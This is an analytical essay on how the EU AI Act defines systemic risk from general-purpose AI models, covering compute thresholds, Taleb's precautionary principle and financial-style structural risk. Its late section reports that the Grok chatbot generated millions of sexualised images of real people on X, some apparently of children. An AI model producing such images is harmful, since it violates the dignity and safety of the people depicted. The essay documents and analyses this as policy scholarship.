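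The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, an undated summary for companies, describes the threshold as under review. The Act's official online text still gave the threshold as 10^25 on 23 November 2026.

Whether the Commission raised or lowered the compute threshold would matter as much as when it did so. If it raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, a model like Llama 3.1 405B would lose the presumption. A model like DeepSeek-V3 would be even further below the threshold, so covering efficient models would require a lower threshold or a test that does not depend on compute.

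### Whether high-impact capabilities are enough

Lawyers disagree about what the first route requires. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that a model must have high-impact capabilities to belong in the class, but must also present a risk that meets the whole definition in Article 3(65). They concede that Article 51 appears to suggest otherwise, since a model qualifies if it meets "any" of the conditions. But they reply that if capabilities alone were enough, a model with near-perfect guardrails would count as a systemic risk merely because it was advanced.

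The procedure in Article 52 gives them some support. It lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement" of high-impact capabilities, so the legislators must have thought that such a model could exist. Under Recital 111, however, a model with high-impact capabilities should count as presenting systemic risks.

The two passages are consistent if a model's capabilities are enough to put it in the class but not always enough to keep it there. The European Commission reads the Act roughly this way. It considers that models with high-impact capabilities typically present systemic risks, and leaves it to providers to prove that a model is an exception.

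If a model had to satisfy the whole definition before entering the class, its developer could wait for the regulator to show that a risk was significant and could spread. Under the Commission's approach, the developer has duties from the start and must argue that the model should leave the class. Guardrails, the example Hacker and colleagues use, would not be enough. The argument might be stronger for a very capable model that only a small, closed group could ever use, because its risks might not be able to spread across the value chain.

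### Three readings of "specific to"

The definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. Hacker and colleagues test three interpretations of this phrase, which lead to very different lists of risks.

If "specific" refers to the kind of harm, the definition covers only harms that the most advanced models alone can contribute to. This would exclude many risks, including some that the legislators plainly had in mind, because older models can also help with cyberattacks, disinformation and discrimination to some degree.

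It could refer instead to the level of risk. The Act defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, and a better model can make the same harm much more probable. Suppose that one novice in ten thousand could complete a dangerous biological procedure with an older model's help, and one in a hundred with a new model's help. The new model makes success a hundred times as likely, so the increase is specific to it, even though the older model also posed some risk. But if both models rejected qualified women at the same rate, the discrimination would not count as a systemic risk on this reading, even if it affected millions of applicants.

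The loosest interpretation requires only that the most advanced models have the capability that causes the harm, even if older models have it too. Writing text is such a capability, so false statements and large-scale discrimination could both qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer the loosest interpretation but conclude that the one based on the level of risk fits the law best. That reading matches the Act's definition of risk and a recital in which the legislators wrote that systemic risks increase with capabilities. Article 51 connects high-impact capabilities with benchmarks and compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough to qualify. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice likewise assume more advanced abilities.

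Their conclusion is persuasive, but it excludes some serious harms. Nudification apps, for example, have done serious harm with image models that were far from the most advanced. Under this interpretation, that harm is a systemic risk only if better models make it significantly worse. The EU's ban on these apps suggests that rules for systems can cover some of the harms that the model class leaves out.

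The phrase "Union market" raises a similar difficulty. Hacker and colleagues note that a narrow, commercial reading could exclude discrimination or damage to democratic debate that had no clear effect on trade. They favour a broader reading in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market. The definition supports their case by listing harm to fundamental rights among the causes of a market impact, but it still seems to require a market impact.

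### When the most advanced models change

Because the standard is relative, Hacker and colleagues describe a "moving target problem". When better models appear, a model that was among the most advanced may no longer qualify, even though its abilities and users have not changed. If progress stalled and many models performed about equally well, it would be hard to say which were the most advanced.

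The European Commission has partly answered this by saying that it expects the models in the class to change as the state of the art advances and society adapts to more capable models. For example, an ability to find a certain type of software flaw is less dangerous once companies have learned to find and fix those flaws themselves. But adaptation may not happen at all, or may happen more slowly than new models are released.

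The fixed compute threshold also slows the effect. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP keeps the presumption even when a competitor releases something better, and the Commission compares a model with its rivals at the time of notification. Older models are more likely to leave the class together, when the Commission raises the threshold.

Hacker and colleagues propose separating the definition of systemic risk from the question of which developers have additional duties, which the Act combines. The law would define systemic risk by the harm, whichever model caused it, and assign the additional duties using thresholds such as compute, benchmark scores, release date or company size. These thresholds could spare small companies, provide a clear rule and direct the regulator's attention to the most likely sources of harm. Models below the thresholds could still be recognised as capable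 of causing systemic harm.

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, is closer to this design. It places systemic-risk duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whether or not their technology is advanced. A similar change to the AI Act would make its definition more accurate, but would not protect anyone from models below the thresholds unless other rules covered those models.

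### Carey's objection to a yes-or-no class

The compute threshold best illustrates Carey's complaint that a two-value classification gives up matching duties to risk. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP is in the same legal class as one trained with a hundred times as much. A model trained with 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP is presumptively outside that class, although users may notice no difference between it and the first model.

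One reply is that duties vary within the class. The European Commission expects a provider's measures to be proportionate to the risks of its model, so the developer of a model just above the threshold should have less to do than the developer of the most capable one. This answers much of the objection. But the developer makes the first assessment of its model's risks, so how well its duties match those risks depends on the regulator's checks. Carey also complains that the Act leaves private companies to decide too much of what systemic risk means.

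A clear numerical boundary also lets developers plan around it and lets regulators enforce it without first agreeing on how dangerous each model is. Five classes would need four boundaries, each open to the same complaint about models on either side of it.

Carey doubts that the boundary provides much certainty, because it depends on what past models could do and the Commission can move it. He compares it with the EU's rules on the mesh size of fishing nets, which were meant to let smaller fish escape. Scientists later questioned removing the larger fish, since this weakened the breeding stock. A threshold for AI models could similarly preserve an assumption that research has made outdated.

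He also says that regulators can determine high-impact capabilities only after a model is on the market or developers have begun to work with it. But developers can test a finished model before release, and the Commission accepts forecasts of benchmark results for models still in training. Recital 111 makes the weaker claim that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after release. This is a reason to repeat the tests later, and the Commission expects developers to assess risks throughout a model's life.

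The legislators could add a higher class for the few most capable models, which would restore some gradation to the law itself. The Commission probably could not do this alone. It can change the thresholds and add benchmarks, but as Carey notes, a delegated act cannot alter an essential element of a law, and a new class with its own duties would almost certainly be an essential element.

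## The view that harm should be classified by whether it spreads and can be undone

In Taleb's theory, the first questions about the harm from using a model are how far it would spread and whether anyone could repair it. The model's capabilities do not settle either question. Taleb and colleagues present the theory as a new version of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against serious threats before they have full proof. Under the version in the Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments may not use scientific uncertainty to justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Taleb and colleagues drop the condition that the measures be cost-effective.

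### Ruin as an absorbing barrier

In probability theory, an absorbing barrier is a state that a process can enter but never leave. For a gambler, the barrier is a fortune of zero, and it can make averages misleading. Suppose a bet gives a player a 99% chance of doubling their money and a 1% chance of losing it all. If a hundred gamblers each take the bet once, the group's wealth will probably come close to doubling. But a gambler who stakes everything on it a hundred times in a row has a 63% chance of going bankrupt.

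Taleb and colleagues measure harm by adding up the destruction for as long as it lasts. On this measure, an oil spill that closes a beach for two years is twice as bad as one that closes it for a year. If the destruction never ends, the total has no limit, so they treat the harm as infinite. They also argue that destroying a whole system is more than ten times as bad as destroying a tenth of it, because complete destruction also takes away the system's future.

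Harm can grow faster than its cause. A fall from ten metres injures a person more than ten times as badly as a fall from one metre. A coffee cup survives millions of small earthquakes a year without wearing out, but one large earthquake can break it for good. Taleb and colleagues conclude that the size of an exposure matters as well as its kind. They would rather people polluted in many unrelated ways on a small scale than in one way on a large scale, because a mistake about any single pollutant would then do less damage.

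Individuals may risk everything they own, but policymakers are responsible for people who never agreed to the risk. For harms short of ruin, Taleb and colleagues still treat precaution as one consideration among others. They note that there was a precautionary case against cigarettes long before the evidence was conclusive.

### Fat tails and the four quadrants

Taleb and colleagues trace fat tails to interdependence. Suppose that each of a hundred towns has a 1% chance of a serious fire in any year. If the fires are independent, the region averages one a year, and the chance that every town has a fire in the same year is 1 in 10^200. If a single cause sets off all the fires together, the average is still one a year, but all hundred towns have a fire in the same year about once a century. Thirty years of records would then have a 74% chance of containing no fires.

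The mathematical definition in the paper's appendix compares a very large total with a very large single loss. For two independent losses from the same fat-tailed distribution:

P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X₁ > x) → 2 as x increases

When the total is extreme, one of the two losses almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it. The number is two because either loss could be the large one. For example, if two people together own ten billion euros, most likely one is a billionaire and the other has ordinary wealth. Weight is different, since two people who together weigh 300 kilograms are probably both heavy.

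In *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb also explained to the podcaster Walker how multiplication produces extreme outcomes. An outbreak that begins with one case and grows continuously at a rate of 0.5 a week reaches about 22,000 cases after twenty weeks. At a rate of 0.6, it reaches about 163,000. This modest difference in the growth rate produces a sevenfold difference in cases, so a forecast of the harm can be very wrong even when the estimated rate is close.

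Uncertainty therefore matters more when tails are fat. Suppose ruin lies ten standard deviations from the average on a bell curve. If the true spread is twice what analysts thought, the chance of ruin rises from about 1 in 10^23 to 1 in 3.5 million, which is still small. In a fat-tailed distribution where the chance of exceeding a loss falls with the square of its size, the same mistake could turn a 1% chance into a 4% chance. Taleb and colleagues conclude that doubts about a model are a reason for more caution. Someone who distrusts climate models, for example, should worry more about emissions.

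Their table of four quadrants combines the shape of the tail with the reach of the exposure:

| | Local exposure | Systemic exposure |
|---|---|---|
| **Thin tails** | I: safe | II: safe, with calculated risks |
| **Fat tails** | III: safe, with rigorous risk management | IV: precaution |

They place genetically modified crops in the fourth quadrant and keep small-scale nuclear power out of it.

The table has no separate category for irreversible harm, although the theory depends on irreversibility. The 2008 financial crisis would belong in the fourth quadrant, but it was not ruin, because economies recovered. The fourth quadrant is therefore best read as a list of candidates for ruin, and an analyst still has to ask whether the system could recover.

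### Judging connections without computing probabilities

Taleb and colleagues say regulators can apply precaution without first estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. An analyst can examine how the parts of a system connect and decide whether harm could spread through it, even without knowing what the harm would be. Oceans, deserts and mountains limit how far a disturbance in one ecosystem can travel, but shipping and air travel carry pests and diseases past these barriers. In an example Taleb gave Walker, an explosion at a small nuclear reactor in California has no effect on a reactor in Bogotá.

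This method works well for ruling cases out, but less well for ruling them in. If no route connects two places, harm cannot travel between them, and this can be known without estimating a probability. If a route exists, something could travel along it, but not necessarily anything ruinous. For example, flights that can carry a deadly virus also carry colds.

Critics have challenged this part of the theory on biological grounds. Parrott Lab, a plant-genetics group at the University of Georgia, thinks the paper assumes that genes from a modified crop would spread into other crops and make them so desirable that farmers everywhere would plant the result, which a new disease would then destroy, starving humanity. The group objects that this chain of events ignores biological constraints. The NESS's *Nassim Taleb, The Precautionary Principle, and GMOs* (2014) calls the argument mathematically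 rigorous but biologically naive, and "too absolute".

Taleb and colleagues reply with what they call the carpenter fallacy. To understand a gambler's chances over a long series of roulette bets, people ask a probabilist, not the carpenter who knows about the wheel. The statistician Gelman (2015), who was generally sympathetic to Taleb's perspective, liked this reply. It is a good answer to anyone who thinks expertise in biology can replace an understanding of extreme risks. But a badly made wheel can favour some numbers, and a carpenter may notice the defect. Similarly, whether genes can spread from one crop to another is a question for biologists, and the answer helps determine which quadrant the crop belongs in.

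Taleb partly concedes this in *Reflections on the Comments About Our Nonnaïve Precautionary Principle*. He accepts as rational any argument that an exposure falls outside the fourth quadrant because its tail is thin or its effects are not systemic. He rejects the claims that fat tails don't exist, that people should never take precautions, or that ordinary statistical tests already cover extreme risks. Parrott Lab's objection is the kind he accepts in principle, whether or not its biology is right.

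### How small risks add up

The theory's best-known mathematical claim is that even a tiny risk of ruin leads to ruin if people keep taking it. If each exposure has the same independent probability p of causing ruin, the chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p)^n. The chance of ruin by then is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Taleb and colleagues mention a risk of one in ten thousand, which gives these results:

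| Number of exposures | Total chance of ruin |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,930 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 50,000 | 99.3% |

At one exposure a day, the chance reaches 50% after nineteen years. At one a year, it takes nearly seven thousand years.

The calculation helps correct the habit of approving risks one at a time. Taleb told Walker that people who compare the pleasure of a single cigarette with its tiny risk are judging the wrong thing, because hardly anyone smokes only once. The agricultural economist Lusk writes in *Taleb on GMOs* that Taleb applies this reasoning to crops, arguing that each new genetic trait seems to add only a little risk, but that the risks accumulate as companies introduce more traits.

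Eventual ruin is certain only if the risk does not shrink too fast, a condition the paper leaves implicit. Suppose the first exposure has a 0.01% chance of causing ruin and each later exposure is half as risky as the one before. The total chance of ruin cannot exceed the sum of these risks, which is only 0.02% even if the exposures continue forever.

If independent risks are each below 100%, ruin is certain in the long run when their sum grows without limit, but there is some chance of surviving forever when the sum stays finite. If the risk falls more slowly than by half at each exposure, ruin can be certain but extremely remote. For example, suppose the risk is one in ten thousand at the first exposure, half of that at the second, a third of the first risk at the third, and so on. The sum grows without limit, but the chance of ruin would reach 50% only after about 10^3010 exposures, more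 than could ever occur.

Whether real risks shrink depends on whether people can learn from failures that stop short of ruin. Taleb and colleagues describe progress as using information from local failures to improve. Engineers who learn from small accidents can make each later use of a technology safer. They have less to learn from if the technology gives no warning before it fails completely, and their experience may not carry over if each use involves a new design. Risks can also grow, for example when people use a technology on a larger scale each year.

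The formula also holds only if each exposure carries an independent risk. Suppose instead that a technology has a one in ten thousand chance of containing a hidden, fatal flaw and is otherwise harmless. Using it ten thousand times cannot raise the chance of ruin above one in ten thousand, because the flaw is either there or it isn't. If each use carried an independent risk of the same size, the total would be 63%. An analyst has to know which case is closer to the truth before applying the formula, and cannot tell from connectivity alone.

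### The step from irreversible to infinite

Taleb and colleagues argue that a risk can be unacceptable even if it is taken only once, because an infinite harm multiplied by any probability above zero is still an infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can offset. *Are some risks just too big to take?*, an account from co-author Rupert Read's university, the University of East Anglia, likewise describes the rule as applying however small the risk of ruin.

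Taleb and colleagues add up harm in a way that can make even a small permanent loss infinite. If a storm destroys a unique but mediocre painting, nobody will ever see it again, and the yearly loss, added up forever, is infinite. They avoid this result by limiting their claim to the complete destruction of a system or of an irreplaceable part of one, but then the scale of the loss matters as well as its permanence.

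They also assume that benefits are always finite. But a vaccine that wipes out a disease saves lives in every later generation. If a permanent harm is infinite because it never ends, a permanent benefit should be infinite for the same reason, and subtracting one infinity from another gives no definite answer.

If any non-zero chance of ruin is enough to forbid an act, almost every act is forbidden. Nobody can prove that opening a new airport or breeding a new strain of wheat has no chance of contributing to a global catastrophe. Treating ruin as infinitely bad also makes it impossible to rank the options by expected harm. A one in ten chance of ruin and a one in a trillion chance both have infinite expected harm, although any sensible person would prefer the smaller chance. A regulator could solve this by always choosing the option with the lowest probability of ruin, but that would require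 the probability estimates that the theory was meant to avoid, and the slightest difference between two estimates would outweigh every other benefit.

Refusing a technology can also increase the risk of ruin. Suppose a new medical technology has a one in a million chance of causing ruin, but lowers the chance of a ruinous natural pandemic from three in a million to one in a million. The total risk is about two in a million with the technology and three in a million without it. In *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (Conjectures and Refutations), Alan Forrester makes a broader version of this argument, which he takes from the physicist David Deutsch. He argues that existing knowledge contains mistakes that could destroy civilisation, so people need to keep inventing to find and correct them.

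Taleb and colleagues warn that an intervention meant to prevent ruin may create new systemic risks. They prefer to remove the cause of the threat or to put up barriers that stop harm from spreading. Taleb's example in the interview is Mao Zedong's campaign to exterminate sparrows, which had been eating insects. The insects multiplied, and Taleb blames the campaign for the famine that followed. The example is a good reason to distrust large interventions in systems that people don't understand, but it doesn't help much with an asteroid or a natural pandemic, where there may be no human activity to stop.

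They also compare growing modified crops to prevent famine with playing Russian roulette to escape poverty. The comparison has some force when the alternative to the gamble is a limited harm, as famine usually is, but it fails when both choices carry a risk of ruin, because declining the gamble no longer guarantees survival.

Treating ruin as a large but finite loss avoids these problems. If the future of humanity is worth a billion times the yearly benefit of some technology, a one in a million chance of ruin has an expected loss of a thousand years of benefits, which few technologies could justify. A one in a trillion chance has an expected loss of only a thousandth of a year's benefit. People can then ignore risks that are small enough while still treating ruin very seriously.

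Irreversibility also gives regulators a reason for caution that does not depend on treating any harm as infinite. A regulator who delays a technology can usually approve it later, after learning more, but cannot correct an irreversible mistake. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open "option value". It can justify waiting, but not indefinitely or regardless of the consequences, since delay also does harm, some of it irreversible.

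### Sunstein's objection and three replies

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the general case against the precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), eleven years before Taleb's paper. He argued that the principle, taken strictly, forbids every option, because regulating a danger and leaving it alone both carry risks. People fail to notice this partly because of a "false belief that nature is benign", which makes the risks of a new technology more visible than the risks it would reduce.

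Taleb and colleagues answer that Sunstein does not distinguish between thin and fat tails or between local harm and global ruin. This removes the disagreement about most of the risks people face, since Taleb and colleagues accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for those risks. They also deny considering nature kind. They trust it because life has survived an enormous number of natural variations over three billion years, whereas engineers have tested new technologies only briefly.

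That record is weaker evidence than it appears, because people can only observe it on a planet where life survived. They would find a record of survival even if life had died out on most planets where it began. Forrester adds that evolution also produces disasters such as the Black Death, which killed 30 to 60 percent of Europe's population. Europe recovered, so the plague was not ruin in Taleb's sense, but it shows that natural processes can cause harm that spreads widely.

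Taleb and colleagues respond separately to what they call the paralysis fallacy, the claim that anyone who took the principle seriously would never cross a road. They point out that one pedestrian's death does not cause other pedestrians to die, and that deaths from road accidents across a population have a thin tail. LSE's *Risky Business*, a later defence of the theory, argues similarly that the worst outcome for the pedestrian is terrible but has a known limit. This answers the charge that the theory forbids everyday risks, but not the stronger form of Sunstein's objection, in which both action and inaction could lead to ruin.

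Another objection is that nobody can prove the Loch Ness monster doesn't exist, so a precautionary thinker would have to act as if it did. Taleb and colleagues reply that the monster could only harm people in or near the loch, and that nobody is deciding whether to swim there. This reply works only because the harm would be local. Someone could just as easily imagine that a new type of radio signal might attract hostile aliens, and that harm would be global and permanent. The theory needs a standard for how plausible a danger must be before it counts, and Taleb and colleagues' phrase "suspected risk" does not provide one.

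Taleb and colleagues come closest to a standard when they discuss the butterfly effect, the idea that a tiny disturbance can produce a storm. A critic asks whether scratching one's nose might end life on Earth. They answer that small disturbances affect large systems only under special conditions, and that the Earth has survived trillions of such disturbances. They treat the remaining risk as practically zero.

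This is the sensible answer, but accepting it means giving up the claim that any probability above zero is decisive. If some risks are small enough to ignore, regulators have to decide how small a risk must be. In *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, Read describes threats "whose downside could be indefinitely bad". This wording is easier to defend than "infinite" because it applies whenever nobody can put a limit on the harm, even if the harm is not literally unlimited.

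The project page of Taleb, Bar-Yam and colleagues, *The Precautionary Principle*, still listed the 2014 paper as under revision. The page also links to a note denying any connection with Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven is worth any earthly sacrifice. The two arguments do differ, since Taleb and colleagues ask for a physical route by which harm could spread. But both involve multiplying a tiny probability by infinity, which causes the same difficulties.

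### What Taleb has said about AI

Taleb's 2014 paper does not classify AI, and a search in early December 2026 found no later paper in which he or his co-authors assign it to a quadrant. He discussed the question in the interview Walker published on 20 September 2024. Walker suggested that current AI did not call for precaution because it did not impose systemic harm, then asked whether that would change if AI could automate AI research and improve itself.

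Taleb replied that he saw no immediate reason to stop AI. He said that robots could not climb stairs and that people could always shut down a computer. When Walker pressed him about self-improvement, he answered, "Okay, then let's see if it can do that." He said that if it could, people should worry and impose constraints then, but that they could not constrain research in advance. Later he asked to be told "once AI starts multiplying."

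In these remarks, Taleb places AI outside the fourth quadrant for now and names a development that would change his mind. The emphasis on multiplication fits his theory. In his reply to critics, he said he used modified organisms as an example partly because they multiply. The distinction between research and deployment also fits, since he told Walker that he opposes releasing modified crops into nature but does not oppose studying them.

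Taleb's reasons for thinking that AI could not cause ruin are less convincing than the distinction. Robots had been climbing stairs for years by 2024, and Walker pointed out that most people who worry about AI don't think it needs robots to be dangerous. Shutting down a computer stops the copy of a model that runs on it, but a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. This weakens one of Taleb's reasons, but it doesn't show that AI could cause ruin.

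Waiting until AI starts to multiply is also hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper, in which Taleb and colleagues warned that evidence of ruin comes too late to prevent it, and that analysts should look for ways harm could spread before any occurs. Taleb could answer that self-improvement would be a warning sign well short of ruin, and that regulators would still have time to act. Whether they would have time depends on how quickly the danger would grow after the first sign. By Taleb's own account, small errors in estimating the growth rate of a multiplying process can lead to very large errors in the predicted result.

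Taleb's recent warnings about AI companies concern a different risk, that of investors losing money. According to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Boom Nearing Its End?*, he told Bloomberg in February 2026 that the rise in AI shares depended too heavily on a few companies. He predicted bankruptcies among software firms and advised investors to protect themselves against a large fall. In October, according to InternetUA's *Насім Талеб про пастку фондового ринку та наївні інвестиції в ШІ* (2026), he said that the pioneers of a new technology are seldom the ones who profit from it and that buying shares in today's AI leaders was naive.

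A bankrupt software company has reached its own absorbing barrier, but its customers can find another supplier and other companies can hire its staff. Taleb's precautionary rule is about ruin for a whole society, and neither report attributes a prediction of such ruin to him. His remarks in both reports are advice to investors. Universa, the firm he advises, sells protection against market crashes.

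Other writers have applied precaution to AI more directly, though usually in a looser sense than Taleb's. Ethics Unwrapped, an educational project at the University of Texas, regards the AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle. That cannot be Taleb's version of the principle, because the Act lets providers sell systemic-risk models while they manage the risks. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) calls for applying the precautionary principle and taking concrete steps against risks that have not yet appeared. But it also argues that extreme risks should not dominate the discussion, because people collectively control the future of AI, perhaps more than they control pandemics or climate change.

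In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) proposes that, for AI and other hazards, the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. On the simplest reading, a failure a thousand times worse must be a thousand times less likely. This rule keeps much of what is persuasive in Taleb's theory without forbidding every act that has a remote chance of disaster. However, it requires at least a rough estimate of how likely AI is to cause such a failure, which an analysis of connections cannot supply.

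## The view that systemic risk arises from connections between models and institutions

Bank regulators used the term "systemic risk" decades before the EU applied it to AI models. Supporters of the structural view want AI law to keep the meaning it had in banking, where a risk is systemic if trouble in one institution can bring down others. To find such risks, a regulator has to study how institutions depend on models and on each other. A model's abilities matter less than how many institutions rely on it and what would happen to them if it failed.

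### From bank failures to online platforms

Banks lend to one another, so one bank's loss can become another's. Suppose four banks each have €3 million of capital to absorb losses, and Bank A loses €11 million on bad property loans. A fails and cannot repay €8 million that it borrowed from Bank B. B then fails and leaves €5 million unpaid to Bank C, which also fails and leaves €2 million unpaid to Bank D. D survives with €1 million of capital. Three banks have failed, although only A made bad property loans. If A had instead borrowed equal amounts from four other banks with the same capital, each would have lost €2 million and all four would have survived. An inspector who looked only at A's size and the loans it made would see no difference between the two cases.

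Hacker and colleagues trace the concept to the Great Depression, when local bank failures set off cascades across the financial system. It entered policy most notably with the Lamfalussy Report of 1990, in which a committee of central bankers studied netting between banks. Under netting, banks add up what they owe one another and pay only the difference. This reduces the number of payments, but if one bank fails before paying, others may not receive money they were counting on to pay their own debts. An EU directive of 1998 tried to reduce this danger in payment and securities systems.

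In one of the most cited definitions, the economists Kaufman and Scott describe systemic risk as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". In 2010 the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board to oversee the financial system, and defined systemic risk as a risk of disruption in that system that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The AI Act's definition also requires an effect on the market, but it ties the risk to the capabilities of a model. Hacker and colleagues object that finance research has focused for decades on how the parts of a system interact rather than on the properties of each part.

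Financial regulators sometimes single out individual firms. Under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US law that followed the 2008 crisis, a council of regulators can place an insurer or lender under stricter supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) lists eleven factors that the council must consider, including the firm's dealings with other large financial companies, its importance as a source of credit and the interconnectedness of its activities. The council singles out a firm because of the damage that the firm's distress could do to everyone else.

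Rather than define systemic risk, the Digital Services Act lists four groups of harm: illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to elections and public debate, and harm to health, children and victims of gender-based violence. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users must assess these risks at least once a year, reduce them and submit to outside audits.

Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, explains that a platform's risk is systemic because of its reach, whereas the AI Act also considers a model's capabilities. A model with few customers can therefore pose systemic risk under the AI Act, while a platform with few users falls outside the rules for the largest platforms. Hacker and colleagues add that the platform rules address harm that passes from user to user, whereas the AI Act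 addresses harm that passes from a model into the products that companies build on it.

### Four dimensions and four levels

Hacker and colleagues compared definitions of systemic risk from finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, and drew four dimensions from them. The first is scale, since a systemic risk affects a large part of a system. The second is collective harm, which is damage to a society or institution that can exceed the sum of the harms to individuals. The third is that the harm may be irreversible. The fourth is complexity, because connections let a failure cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict.

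Recruitment shows how collective harm differs from a simple total of individual errors. Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects one qualified applicant in ten. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, the chance that a qualified applicant is rejected by all ten employers is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model in the same way, the chance is one in ten. Qualified applicants suffer one wrongful rejection on average in both cases, but in the second case a tenth of them cannot get a job from any of the employers.

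This is also an example of what Hacker and colleagues call single-model risk, which arises when many institutions depend on one model or platform. They give the example of a leading language model whose biased outputs affect hiring, lending and content moderation at the same time.

Multi-model risk arises when separate models fail together. Several banks might buy trading models from different companies, but if the models learned from similar data, they might all sell on the same day and deepen a fall in prices. Buying from different suppliers protects the banks only if the models make different mistakes.

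Model-platform risk comes from building AI into a large platform that spreads its output or takes users' reactions to it as input. For example, a recommendation system that promotes whatever people click on can keep showing them content that matches what they already believe.

Model-institution risk comes from building AI into institutions such as police forces, courts and banks. Hacker and colleagues mention predictive policing. A police force using a model trained on past arrests sends more officers to districts where it made many of those arrests. The officers then find more offences there than in districts they seldom visit, and the new arrests go into the data for the next forecast. The original bias can persist even if the districts have the same crime rates.

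The levels help a regulator decide where to look, but the dimensions are less useful for deciding which risks count as systemic. Hacker and colleagues set no minimum score for any dimension, and they conclude that large-scale discrimination, false statements by chatbots and AI's environmental damage can all be systemic. When ChatGPT falsely connected a Norwegian man with the murder of children, the harm to him was serious, but they would not call it systemic if such cases remained exceptional. Such harm would become systemic if false statements were so common that people stopped trusting their sources of information, including evidence in court.

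The environmental case is less convincing. Hacker and colleagues treat environmental risk as interconnected because a hotter planet needs more cooling, which uses more energy. By that standard, air conditioners would also pose systemic risk. A legislator who adopted the framework would need a further test, or the category would cover almost every widely used product with harmful side effects.

### Grok's images on X

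Hacker and colleagues call the images that the chatbot Grok produced on the social network X "a nearly perfect example" of model-platform risk. Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok and owns X. Users could ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph of a real person, and Grok then posted the result publicly.

Interest surged on 31 December 2025, after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from that date, about fourteen times as many as in the nine days before. They ran two AI models over 525,000 of the images and checked a selection by hand. They conservatively estimated that 41 percent of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images of women.

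The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that studies online abuse, reached a higher figure with a broader definition that included men and children. It classified about 65 percent of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised, which implies just over three million in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000. Because that estimate rests on so few images, sampling error means the true figure could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

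People could already make such images. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual images of real people, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Videos and still images are not directly comparable, but experts told Conger and colleagues that images had never spread so publicly or on such a scale as they did on X. X made the images easy to request and showed them to a huge audience, which could include the person shown and people who might copy the request.

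X's response also separated the model from the platform. On 8 January it restricted image requests to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. It later blocked requests to Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. When Conger and colleagues published their findings on 22 January, people could still make sexual images in private with Grok's own app and website. X had reduced the public spread of the images but left much of the ability to make them in place. This supports the structural view, although nobody counted the private images, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the abuse stopped and how much continued in private.

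The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions, and whether X should have sent the Commission a special risk report before adding them. The Commission wrote in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised". The €120 million fine it imposed on X in December 2025 was for other breaches, including deceptive design, according to SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems*.

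Vergnolle (2026) reports in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that the case was still open in early December 2026. By then, X had published three annual risk reports, none of which mentioned Grok as a possible risk. One report rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have included it.

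The omission matters for the AI Act too. Under one of its recitals, if a company builds a model into a very large platform and manages the platform's risks under the Digital Services Act, regulators should presume that it has met the matching duties in the AI Act. The presumption does not extend to significant risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. This avoids duplicate work but makes sense only if the platform's assessment includes the model. If the company assesses the platform without the chatbot, and the AI Act's regulators rely on that assessment, nobody examines how the two interact. Hacker and colleagues therefore want a combined assessment that looks for risks that would be missed under either law alone.

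### Why a less advanced model can carry systemic risk

If connections make a risk systemic, a model can pose a systemic risk without being among the most advanced. For example, if every large bank in a country used the same small credit-scoring model, a fault in it could lead them to deny loans to thousands of sound businesses in the same week. A much more capable model that only a few researchers can use might have no comparable effect. The Act's compute threshold would not cover the credit model, although its rules for high-risk uses would apply when the model is used to score individuals.

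Ordinary technology has already caused this kind of harm. Hacker and colleagues mention nudification apps, as well as old AI systems in banks that keep failing because of accumulated shortcuts in the software.

They also use false statements by chatbots to show how capability and risk can move in opposite directions. They cite a 2024 study that found error rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for its successor, GPT-4. Both models are out of date, but the arithmetic still applies. If people ask the better model ten times as many questions, it will give about seven times as many false answers, so wider use increases the total harm despite the lower error rate. Under the reading of "specific" that Hacker and colleagues think fits the Act best, this harm may not count as systemic, because the more capable model is less likely to get any given answer wrong.

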